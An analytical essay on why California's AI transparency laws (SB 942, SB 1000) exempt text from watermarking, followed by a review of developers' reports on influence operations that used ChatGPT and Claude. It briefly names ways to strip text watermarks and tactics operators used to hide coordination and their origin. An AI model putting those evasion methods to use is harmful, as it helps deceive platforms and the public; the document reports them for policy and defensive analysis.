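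On 9 April the trade association TechNet and three other business groups wrote to oppose the bill. TechNet's *SB 942 (Wicks)* (2024) states that "there isn't a program that can watermark text" and asks for all references to text watermarking to be removed. The groups wrongly said the bill required hidden watermarks in all content, when that requirement had never included text. Their objection was stronger against the checking tool, because a company that doesn't mark its text needs some other way to recognise it.

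The letter did not immediately change the bill's coverage of text. The California Legislature's draft of 16 May dropped a public registry of checking tools, which TechNet had called redundant, but kept every duty that applied to text. The Senate passed this version on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). Yet the press release on the vote from Senator Josh Becker's office, *Senate Advances Groundbreaking A.I. Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, mentioned labels only for images, videos and audio, so text may not have mattered much even to Becker, the bill's author.

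*California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis dated 18 June by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill excluded text because embedding disclosures in it was "not yet feasible at scale". The committee's amendments deleted the word "text" from the duties but left the phrase "other digital content", which the committee warned could still include text. The California Legislature's draft of 3 July kept the phrase. Its draft of 19 August removed the phrase, delayed the law until 2026, and required companies to include details such as the AI system's name only where technically feasible.

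Five days later the business groups moved from opposing the bill to being neutral. Hoffman, Daylami and colleagues (2024) wrote in *SB 942 (Becker)* that the amendments and the delay had eased their concerns about feasibility, but they didn't mention text. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 19 September.

| Version | Checking tool | Visible label | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March and 16 May 2024 | Text, images, audio and video | Text, images and video | Images, audio and video |
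| 3 July 2024 | Images, audio, video and "other digital content" | The same media, if the user wants a label | Images, audio, video and "other digital content" |
| 19 August 2024 | Images, audio and video | Images, audio and video, if the user wants a label | Images, audio and video |
| SB 1000, September 2026 | Images, audio and video | None | Images, audio and video |

### Whether text watermarks were feasible in 2024

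Taken literally, TechNet's claim was wrong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had published their green-list watermark in 2023. Willison (2024), a software developer commenting on a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that OpenAI's own prototypes had been working for about two years. Google announced its text watermark five weeks after TechNet's letter.

TechNet's *Floor Alert SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) nevertheless repeats the claim while urging a vote against the 16 May draft, which the legislature published two days after Google's announcement. The alert's summary of the bill still includes the registry that the draft had dropped, so TechNet may simply have reused parts of its April letter.

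A weaker version of the claim, that text watermarking was "not yet feasible at scale", is fair. No text watermark was ready for every company to use, and none survived heavy editing. Google didn't publish its method until October 2024, after SB 942 had become law. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) reports OpenAI's view that getting around its watermark was "trivial". A user could translate the text, have another AI rewrite it, or insert a special character between words and then remove it.

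But image watermarks were fragile too. In the same letter, TechNet wrote that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every available watermarking method and added fake watermarks to images. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), Becker replied that watermarks wouldn't prevent all abuse but would still give some protection. The legislature took this view of images and required marks that were hard to remove "to the extent technically feasible". It could have accepted imperfect marks for text on the same terms, as EU law does. Something besides difficulty must have made imperfect marks seem worth having for images but not for text.

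The difficulty of watermarking also does not explain why text lost its visible label. A chatbot can easily add "AI generated" to an answer or show the notice beside it, as Chinese services do. Users can delete such a label, but the bill required labels to be permanent only as far as feasible.

The Assembly committee suggested that companies could build the checking tool by keeping a record of everything their systems produced, perhaps as cryptographic hashes, which would have worked for some text. A hash is a short code calculated from the exact content, so identical copies have the same hash and almost any change produces a different one. The method suits text better than images because copying a comment preserves every character, whereas social media platforms usually recompress photographs, which changes their hashes. A company could have recognised an unedited copy of the forty-word reservoir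 comment without any watermark.

### The 2026 revision

SB 942 took effect in August 2026, and Becker's follow-up bill, SB 1000, gave the legislature a chance to reconsider whether to cover text. If text had been left out mainly because it was hard to verify, better technology should have made the legislature more likely to include it.

By then, AI companies were marking text and the EU's Code of Practice specified how to do it. Yet the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), dated six days after the Code's publication, says that "how text should be watermarked is far less clear" than how to watermark images and video. The sentence is nearly identical to one in the committee's 2024 analysis. The committee was right that text watermarks were still weaker, but its 2026 analysis doesn't discuss the progress since 2024.

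The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) notes that generative AI can create text and code as well as images and music, but it doesn't propose a duty for text or code. None of the letter writers quoted by the Senate and Assembly committees asked for one, and the Assembly committee recorded no opposition to the bill. TechNet offered its support if the legislature made further changes, none of which concerned text.

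SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect at once, according to CalMatters (2026). It extends the duties to AI companies of any size, so the duties also apply to people who download an open-source system, alter it and offer it to the public. Companies may now send users to another organisation's checking tool. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that the requirements for hidden marks and a checking tool still apply only to images, video and audio. The law's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text, so the law covers a company that offers a chatbot, but the company has to mark only the images, video and audio that the chatbot makes.

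The revision also abolished the visible label, for reasons unrelated to whether companies could add one. The Senate committee reported concerns that people could easily fake such labels and confuse others. One supporter, the company ForensicVB, cited reports that offenders were labelling real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated so that investigators would give them lower priority.

SB 1000 is evidence that difficulty doesn't fully explain the gaps, but other factors make it an imperfect test. Becker presented the bill as a set of corrections to the existing law, and a new duty for text might have lost it industry support. OpenAI announced its watermark for EU text only five days after the bill became law, according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Lawmakers could reasonably have wanted to see how text watermarks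 performed in Europe first.

Inertia may also explain some of the gaps. Once a law omits text, later bills can copy the omission without anyone reconsidering it. An advocacy group quoted by the Senate committee says Washington State has passed a bill, HB 1170, that mirrors California's requirements.

The EU's rules show that California didn't have to leave out text. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, three academics who chaired the EU Code's working group on marking state that California's law "played an instrumental role" in shaping their rules. They faced the same technical problems as California, but the AI Act already required marks on text, so they had to find a way to mark it.

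### Five other explanations

Lawmakers may have concentrated on pictures and sound because the best-known harms involved them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2024 analysis describes sexual images of Taylor Swift, manipulated images of 16 eighth-grade students in California, and a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after a video call with fake colleagues. It also covers a damaging fake recording of a Slovak election candidate and phone calls imitating President Biden's voice, made to between 5,000 and 20,000 people in New Hampshire. It includes no comparable case of AI-written text.

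Fake recordings may also seem more dangerous than fake writing. The Senate Judiciary Committee begins its analysis by observing that recordings and photographs "can be powerful evidence of the truth". If someone writes that the mayor poisoned the reservoir, readers will probably ask how the writer knows, but a recording of the mayor admitting it seems credible without a witness.

This concern influenced the tools as well as the laws. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it had worked on marks for audiovisual content before marks for text because people widely considered audiovisual content riskier. The priority was older than SB 942. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to identify AI-generated "audio or visual content", but the promise didn't cover text.

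Another possible reason is that people have rights over their own face and voice. California law defines a deepfake as audio or visual content in which people appear to say or do things they didn't, without their consent. Another California bill from 2024, SB 970, would have brought AI-manipulated media under the state's laws on likeness and false impersonation. These rights would explain rules about depictions of real people, including the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, but not SB 942, which also requires a mark in AI-generated pictures that show no people.

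Free-speech law could discourage legislators from regulating text, but the rulings against California's election deepfake laws don't show that text is legally harder to regulate, because those laws mainly concerned pictures, video and sound. California passed three such laws in 2024, and legal challenges have since blocked two, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in 2026. A federal judge struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds and AB 2655 because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. Neither committee that analysed SB 942 in 2024 gave free speech as a reason for omitting text.

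Free speech explains the differences in how countries regulate text better than difficulty of verification does. The EU's exception for text under editorial responsibility protects ordinary publishing, and China has no equivalent.

Industry pressure fits the order of events fairly well. TechNet asked for text to be removed, text was removed, and TechNet became neutral. But the hidden-mark duty already omitted text before TechNet wrote, and the legislature rejected many of the group's other arguments, including its preference for waiting for a federal standard. A rival bill, AB 3211, would have required large platforms to detect and label inauthentic text, partly by analysing how users behaved. CCIA, which also signed TechNet's letter, reported that this bill faced greater opposition and stalled in the Senate. CCIA attributed this to the bill's broad scope and complexity, so its failure isn't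 good evidence about the text provision alone.

Pressure and difficulty are also hard to separate, because lawmakers learn much of what they know about feasibility from companies. OpenAI had both technical and commercial reasons not to mark text, and a company in that position can more easily ask lawmakers for an exemption on technical grounds. Nothing in the record suggests TechNet knew its claim was false. But the claim could influence the bill whether or not it was true, so legislators' beliefs about the difficulty may have mattered more than the difficulty itself.

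Finally, some rules are meant only for things that people perceive. The European Commission gave this reason for excluding source code and browser actions from the EU's marking duty. That reason could also explain why no draft of California's SB 942 mentioned code or agent actions, although the state's committees didn't discuss the question. It can't explain why California left out text, since people read text.

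### Where the predictions differ

Most of these explanations predict strong rules for images, so finding such rules doesn't help much in choosing between them. The explanations differ in what they predict about text, code and actions, and about what would persuade lawmakers to extend the rules.

| Explanation | Text | Code | Agent actions | What would extend coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of verification | Long text first, short text later | Omitted until marks work | Included where agents can sign their requests | Better technology |
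| Visible harm | Omitted until a notorious case | Omitted until a notorious case | Omitted until a notorious case | A well-publicised victim |
| Rights over likeness | Mostly omitted | Omitted | Omitted unless an agent impersonates someone | Wider personal rights |
| Free-speech limits | Omitted, or included with exceptions for publishers | Uncertain, since US courts have treated some code as speech | Included more readily than text | Court decisions |
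| Industry pressure | Omitted where compliance is costly | Omitted where compliance is costly | Omitted where compliance is costly | Companies adopting marks anyway |
| Rules for what people perceive | Included at any length | Omitted even if easy to mark | Omitted unless a person is meant to notice | A different purpose for the law |

Code is the best case for testing whether the rules omit something because it is hard to verify or because it falls outside their purpose. Suppose someone invented a watermark that survived every edit and never damaged a program. If lawmakers had omitted code because it was hard to verify, they should then add it. Under the EU's stated purpose, they would still leave it out, because code would still be a set of instructions for a computer.

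No such watermark exists, but agent actions provide a similar test. An agent can already sign even a single click, yet the EU excludes browser actions from marking. This is strong evidence that the exclusion depends on the law's purpose. It isn't conclusive, because few agents signed their requests when the Commission wrote its Guidelines, and lawmakers may not have known that agents could do so.

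The evidence on code is less clear. The Code's drafters asked for advice on marking it, which suggests they wanted to include it if they could. The Commission may have excluded code because of the law's purpose, or it may have cited that purpose to avoid imposing a duty that nobody knew how to meet. The Commission's internal drafts or its correspondence with the drafters might show which.

The explanation from visible harm best fits California's 2026 result on text. Companies had started marking text, so difficulty and compliance costs had fallen, but the committees still illustrated the problem mainly with fake images, voices and videos. In 2026 the Assembly committee also mentioned an FBI warning about fictitious social media and dating profiles, and one supporter of SB 1000 mentioned academic integrity, but neither led to a proposal on text.

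Harm and difficulty of verification can also work together as explanations. Legislators may accept an unreliable watermark only if they think the harm is serious enough. If so, the weaknesses of watermarks counted against covering text in 2024 because nobody had shown the committee a text scandal as alarming as the images of schoolchildren. This explanation fits the record of SB 942 better than harm or difficulty alone, though it doesn't appear in any of the documents.

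### Whether marking matters more than detection

China and the EU both require marks on text, so the difficulty of marking text doesn't prevent a legislature from covering it. But in both cases that difficulty weakened the protection. China relies mainly on visible labels, and the EU's Code exempts short free-form text from watermarking.

Rules cover images and video extensively, even though published tests suggest that unmarked fakes in these media are harder to detect than undisguised AI articles of a few hundred words. If lawmakers had prioritised what detectors recognise best, ordinary AI prose would have stronger rules than video.

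The third premise is therefore more plausible if "hard to verify" means hard to mark. Images, audio and video are the easiest to mark, followed by long text, then short text and code. The EU Code's requirements follow the same order. In 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also relied on marks to defend SB 942's checking tool against critics who said AI detectors were unreliable. The committee replied that a company needed to recognise only its own system's output, which was easier because the company knew what marks it had added.

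Ease of marking doesn't explain several facts. Agent actions are easy to sign, but no rule requires marking them. Texas passed its law on deepfake videos of candidates in 2019, before AI companies routinely marked their output, so the ease of marking video can't have been the reason. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't depend on marks, because it covers real images as well as fake ones.

Causation may also run the other way. Images may be easier to mark partly because companies and governments worried about them first and put more work into marking them. Some of the difference comes from the content itself, because words can't be changed invisibly the way pixels can. But Anthropic and OpenAI introduced text watermarks in 2026, after the EU created a legal duty to mark text. If the EU had waited for every major company to mark text voluntarily, it might have waited much longer.

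### Comparisons with other fields

A similar problem arises in the workplace. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when employers reward the work they can measure, workers may neglect the rest. Teachers who earn bonuses for their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

Suppose a worker has two equally valuable tasks and the employer can measure only one of them, with some random error. In a simple version of the model, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

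b = (1 − c) / (1 + rσ²(1 − c²))

Here σ² is the variance of the measurement error, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and c is how much harder work on one task makes work on the other. The more the tasks compete, the less the employer should reward the one that is easy to measure. If rσ² is 1, the best rate is 0.5 when the tasks don't compete (c = 0), about 0.29 when c is 0.5, and close to zero when c is close to 1.

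If the same engineers work on marks for images and for text, heavy fines for unmarked images alone could delay the work on text. Holmström and Milgrom's model therefore gives a reason to avoid uneven rules, but it doesn't explain why legislatures adopt them. An employer who applied the model would weaken the incentive for the measurable task or find a way to measure the other one. The comparison also fails if a company can hire a second team, because the two tasks then hardly compete for engineers' time. And a legislature has to satisfy voters, courts and lobbyists, whereas the employer in the model only maximises the value of the work.

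*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, examines how regulators choose between types of rule. A regulator can require a particular technology, set a standard for results, or require companies to plan and document their own controls. Coglianese and Lazer argued that planning requirements are most useful when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all. In food safety, one of their examples, inspectors can't test every piece of meat for bacteria, so processors have to identify where contamination could occur and monitor those points.

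On this argument, output that is hard to verify should get a different kind of rule rather than none. The EU does this to some extent for public-interest text, since publishers that sign the Code and rely on the exception for human review have to document how they review AI-written articles. An inspector can check that process without being able to tell who wrote a particular sentence. But this kind of inspection is harder for AI than for food, because anyone can run an open-weight model at home, while food inspectors know where the factories are. The goals also differ, since bacteria in meat are dangerous in themselves but a comment isn't harmful merely because an AI wrote it.

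Arms control offers the closest historical parallel. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of underground silos and submarine launch tubes for long-range nuclear missiles. Each country could use satellites to count the other's silos and observe submarines under construction, but not to see how many warheads a missile carried. The agreement didn't limit warheads, and both countries went on to fit several to a single missile, so their arsenals grew within the limits. Similarly, rules that cover only AI images could lead people who want to deceive others to use text.

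The comparison has limits. Missile silos are large, few and controlled by governments, while private companies and individuals generate AI text in enormous quantities. A warhead also needs a launcher to reach a distant target, so limiting launchers restricted warheads to some extent, whereas a rule on images doesn't restrict text at all.

The United States had another reason besides verification for leaving out warheads. It was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles in 1972 and was reluctant to give up its lead, much as AI companies had commercial reasons not to mark text. But when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1991 treaty to let inspectors examine missiles on site, they also limited warheads. Better verification led to wider coverage in this case, as the third premise would predict. In California, text watermarks improved between 2024 and 2026, but the law's coverage stayed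 the same.

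## What developers' reports on influence operations show

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to sway public opinion. Since 2024, AI companies have published reports on operations that used their systems. These reports are the best available test of the fourth premise, that the outputs oversight covers less well matter for real misuse. In the operations counted below, operators used AI for text more often than for any other output. But most of the AI-written comments reached almost nobody, and a company that mainly sells a chatbot will find more misuse of text than of video.

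### Eleven operations

OpenAI has published the longest series of these accounts. By October 2026 it had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The count here covers eleven of them, from these publications:

- OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024): Bad Grammar and Doppelganger (both Russian), Spamouflage (Chinese), the International Union of Virtual Media or IUVM (Iranian), and Zero Zeno, the work of an Israeli company called STOIC;
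- OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025): the return of a Russian operation that OpenAI had first exposed a year earlier;
- OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026): Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs (both Chinese);
- OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026): the International Burke Institute;
- OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October 2026: Dark Clark (Russian) and Bogus Bylines (Iranian).

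These come mainly from the beginning and end of the series, so they may not be typical of the other 19.

Each campaign counts once, however many accounts it had. An output counts if the operators made it with AI for the campaign, even if they used another company's tool. Scripts and video prompts count as text. Requests that the AI refused and reports that the operators wrote for their own bosses don't count. "Automation" means code for posting or managing accounts without a person doing each step. The last column gives the operation's highest rating on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6.

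| Operation | Made with AI | What led investigators to it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Text, code, automation | Unclear | 1 |
| Doppelganger | Text | Earlier research by others | 2 |
| Spamouflage | Text, code | Earlier research by others | 2 |
| IUVM | Text | Earlier research by others | 2 |
| Zero Zeno | Text, images | Earlier research by others | 2 |
| Stop News | Text, images, video | OpenAI's earlier investigation | 2 |
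| Data Center Bandwagon | Text, images, code, automation | Unclear | No separate rating |
| Tech and Tariffs | Text, images | Unclear | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Text, images | AI-generated social media posts | 3 |
| Dark Clark | Text | Unclear | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines | Text | Unclear | 4 |

Text appears in all eleven operations, images in five, code in three, automation in two and video in one. At least eight used AI to write short comments or posts, which the EU's code leaves unmarked if they are under 200 tokens. Seven used it to write, translate or edit articles.

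The image count may be slightly low, because OpenAI noted in 2024 that operators "occasionally" generated images such as cartoons but didn't say which operators. Audio is also uncertain. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that Dark Clark's operators had ChatGPT write scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, but doesn't say whether an AI voice read the scripts.

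### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo published the Breakout Scale with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, in 2020. He later became principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, so OpenAI grades its own cases on a scale that its own investigator designed. An operation's category depends on how far its content spreads:

1. It stays on one platform, in the community where it began.
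2. It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading.
3. It appears on several platforms and spreads among real users.
4. Mainstream media repeat it uncritically.
5. A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it.
6. It leads to a change in policy, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

The scale measures how content spreads, not how many people see it or whether it changes their minds. A Stop News video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI put the operation in Category 2 because it found no significant spread to real communities. Dark Clark reached Category 5 after one politician responded to a story it had started.

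Dark Clark's operators said in internal reports that they posed as a regional education authority in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools in May 2026, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Polish news report on the event then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

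This is the furthest any operation in OpenAI's series has spread, but it is weak evidence about the reach of AI-written text. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and it is unclear from the accounts of the case whether an AI wrote the email to the schools. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value.

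Seven of the ten rated operations are in Category 1 or 2. The three higher ratings all date from August to October 2026 and went to operations that invented an institution or a set of journalists instead of relying only on fake social media accounts.

The ratings can change. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3 because several British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 after researchers, including those at VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, showed that the partnerships were probably fake. The operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge.

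### A dozen accounts on Telegram

The Bad Grammar operation closely resembles the reservoir hoax, which also used a script and short comments. The operators first used OpenAI's models to debug code apparently meant to automate posting on the messaging app Telegram. They then had the models write replies to particular Telegram posts, and at least a dozen accounts posted those replies.

The English comments came from invented Americans of different backgrounds and political views, and often argued against US support for Ukraine. Sometimes two of these personas took opposite sides under the same post. The Russian comments accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their people to the West.

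Very few of the operation's comments got any likes or replies. The comments were usually a minority of the replies to a post, so they didn't drown out other views. The operators also posted some of the model's refusals, which revealed that an AI was involved. OpenAI gave the operation the lowest rating, Category 1.

### Almost 100 articles under seven false names

The operators of Bogus Bylines posed as seven journalists who didn't exist. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write emails offering the articles to editors. Antoniuk reports that almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and that one of those outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

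NPR names two of the outlets. One is the community section of the US political site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without staff review. The other is the UK-based Middle East Monitor. NBC News reported that it published at least 21 articles by four of the false authors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the operators language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such language a few years ago.

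The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few views, likes or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. The operators used the same AI for both, so the difference is probably due more to the outlets' existing audiences than to the quality of the writing.

A watermark might not have exposed the articles if ChatGPT only polished drafts, and OpenAI didn't announce its plans for text watermarking until the campaign was almost over. The editors could have uncovered the deception by checking whether the authors existed, which would have worked even if no AI had been involved.

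OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a Chinese actor that placed long articles critical of the United States in mainstream Latin American outlets and also wrote social media comments.

### Code and account management

None of the eleven operations used AI mainly for code. Data Center Bandwagon came closest, using it for code and for planning how to manage accounts. OpenAI traced the operation to what was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments.

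The team posed as ordinary Americans on X and complained that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. It posted links to real news stories with AI-generated comments and images. It also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts automatically and manage interactions across several platforms. For more routine work, it used ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets.

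The operators also had ChatGPT edit reports on how to run the accounts. One report about Facebook recommended building believable personas from everyday life, mixing ordinary posts with paid ads, and keeping backup accounts. It also advised keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook wouldn't notice they were coordinated.

A watermark in the login code would not have helped anyone outside the company, because a script like this normally stays on the operators' own computers, and Facebook and X see only what it does. The lack of a marking rule for code therefore made little difference here, although it could matter more for code that reaches other people, such as malware.

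Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operation that used AI mainly to manage accounts. A commercial service ran more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. It used Claude to write comments in the personas' languages and to decide, based on the client's political aims, whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post.

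The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their content went viral, and Anthropic concluded that the service valued lasting relationships with other users over sudden popularity. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the case to the people behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had exposed in 2024.

Facebook could see which account gave a like and when, but not that Claude had decided to give it. This is the clearest case in these reports of an AI agent's actions mattering apart from any text it wrote, because the service could have used Claude to run the personas even if people had written every comment.

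### How investigators trace an operation

Investigators often start with how accounts behave. When Doppelganger posted a meme on the website 9GAG, three to five accounts would reply with messages such as "hahaha" or "lol". These accounts engaged only with the campaign's posts, and most had been created on the same date. Many ordinary 9GAG users called them bots. On X, Doppelganger's typical post had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, a pattern that real readers rarely produce.

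Connections between accounts can reveal more of the network. Many of Doppelganger's posts on X contained a link to an apparently random address, which redirected to websites that researchers had already attributed to the operation. Several Zero Zeno accounts had the same profile picture, and sometimes two of them replied to the same post.

In the Tech and Tariffs case, OpenAI used such links to connect the campaign to a second group of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they repeatedly shared the campaign's posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Investigators could therefore find the second group without knowing whether an AI had written any of its posts.

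An AI company can also read the operators' prompts, which someone reading the finished comments can't see. OpenAI reports that the people promoting the International Burke Institute wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One Tech and Tariffs operator called the campaign's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with posts.

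Operators sometimes reveal far more to a chatbot than the text they intend to publish. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese operators had ChatGPT write performance reviews of their propaganda work for their bosses. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in February 2026, an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

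Companies rely on each other and on outside researchers. OpenAI credits earlier work on the Doppelganger operation by Meta, Microsoft and the research group EU DisinfoLab, and on Zero Zeno by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. OpenAI also sends its findings to other companies, which can look for the same accounts and web addresses on their platforms.

### Whether watermarks or detectors helped

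OpenAI doesn't credit a watermark or an automated content detector in its accounts of the nine operations it exposed before October 2026. NPR, Antoniuk and Bot Mutiny don't mention one either in their coverage of Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines.

Investigators saw visual signs of an older type of image generator in Zero Zeno's profile pictures. Their judgement was the nearest thing to a content detector in the reports. Text was also sometimes recognisable as AI-written. For example, IUVM once published an article whose website tags included the model's reply to the request for tags.

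The International Burke Institute investigation began with AI-generated social media posts, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it recognised them. It may have matched them to its own records. In 2024, it illustrated the Bad Grammar case with public Telegram comments that matched text its models had generated for the network. Such a match is convincing only if the wording is distinctive.

Anthropic uses classifiers to find harmful requests and answers in conversations with Claude. The classifiers don't have to determine whether an AI wrote a text, since Anthropic already knows that Claude wrote the answers.

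ChatGPT's text had no watermark when OpenAI investigated these cases, so the lack of credit for watermarks in the reports doesn't show that they are useless. Google would be a better test, because it has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. The lack of any mention of origin records on images is more informative, because OpenAI was already attaching them to its generated images when it exposed the two Chinese campaigns in June 2026. Platforms may have removed those records, or the investigators may not have needed them.

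A social media platform can't see the operators' prompts, so it has more reason to want a detector. But a detector would produce many false positives on a large platform. Signs of coordination are also more useful, because a network of fake accounts usually breaks the platform's rules, while ordinary users can lawfully write posts with AI.

### What the companies can't see

Each AI company sees only its own users. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for influence operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own machines. OpenAI can't read the prompts given to those models or match their outputs. The most careful operators may therefore be missing from its reports, which would make influence operations look clumsier than they are.

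A chatbot company's reports will also contain a lot of text because chatbots mostly produce text. Suppose there are 100 operations, half of which rely on text and half on video. If the company finds 40% of the text operations but only 4% of the video ones, it will report 20 text operations and two video ones. Text will then account for 91% of its cases, although the true share is 50%. This partly explains the eleven out of eleven for text in the table. The low number for video may only reflect which company was looking.

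The Stop News operation shows that a developer may not be able to trace the use of another company's tools. The operators used ChatGPT to write a script in Russian, divided it into two-sentence pieces, and asked for a video prompt for each piece. They then made the video with another company's AI, but OpenAI couldn't confirm which company's. If the operators had written the script and prompts by hand, OpenAI would have had no record of the video.

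The companies' own restrictions also affect the results. Doppelganger's operators tried to generate cartoons of European politicians, but OpenAI's models refused. The operators had no trouble generating text, so a count of what they produced understates their interest in images.

Reports from other companies differ in ways that fit this explanation. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), based on activity in Gemini, found influence operators using the chatbot for research, translation, and developing personas and messages. Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of that use. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024), based on monitoring of the wider internet, focused much more on pictures and sound. It described AI-generated newsreaders and memes from the group behind Spamouflage, and a recording, probably fake, of the businessman Terry Gou endorsing a candidate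 in Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. YouTube removed the recording before many people heard it.

Companies also choose which cases to publish, although some proposals would require such reporting. OpenAI's June 2026 report concerned criticism of US data centres and false claims about OpenAI's own security, and the company has a commercial interest in both subjects. OpenAI acknowledged that the campaigns exploited existing public concerns and found no meaningful spread beyond the campaigns' own accounts. Outsiders can check the public posts, as VIGINUM did for Stop News, but they can't check the prompts or count the cases that a company left out.

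### Evidence from outside the companies

In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a propaganda website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from other sources. Some published articles still contained parts of the instructions to the model, which revealed the use of AI.

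The researchers compared articles from before and after the propaganda site adopted AI. After the switch, the site published more and covered a wider range of topics. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, so AI might not explain the whole increase.

The rewritten articles also helped the site look like a real newspaper, which made its more damaging stories easier to believe. In late 2023 DC Weekly helped spread a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid, and some members of Congress repeated it. The claim had first appeared in an online video, so the AI text helped make it seem credible but was not its source.

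In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues measured the effect of individual articles. They took the main claims of real propaganda articles, had the language model GPT-3 write new articles making the same claims, and surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the instructions or discarded weak articles, GPT-3's propaganda was about as persuasive as the original.

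The GPT-3 result is good evidence that AI text can persuade people who read it. It can't show how many people would choose to read such text, or whether they would still agree a month later. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models, so the result probably underestimates how persuasive AI text can now be.

An unauthorised experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to real conditions. Over several months ending in early 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to the researchers' draft, these comments changed people's minds several times more often than human comments did, and no user raised the concern that AI might have written them. The researchers abandoned publication after the forum's moderators objected to the secrecy, so the result never went through peer review. People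 in that forum are also unusually willing to reconsider their views.

### How serious the gap is if few people read the text

The low ratings are a reason to worry less about unmarked comments, because if hardly anyone reads a comment, it matters little whether people can tell that an AI wrote it. Someone who can generate 10,000 comments still needs accounts that people trust and a place where people will read them. Nimmo said in 2024 that AI increases volume and improves translation but doesn't solve the problem of distribution, as reported in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

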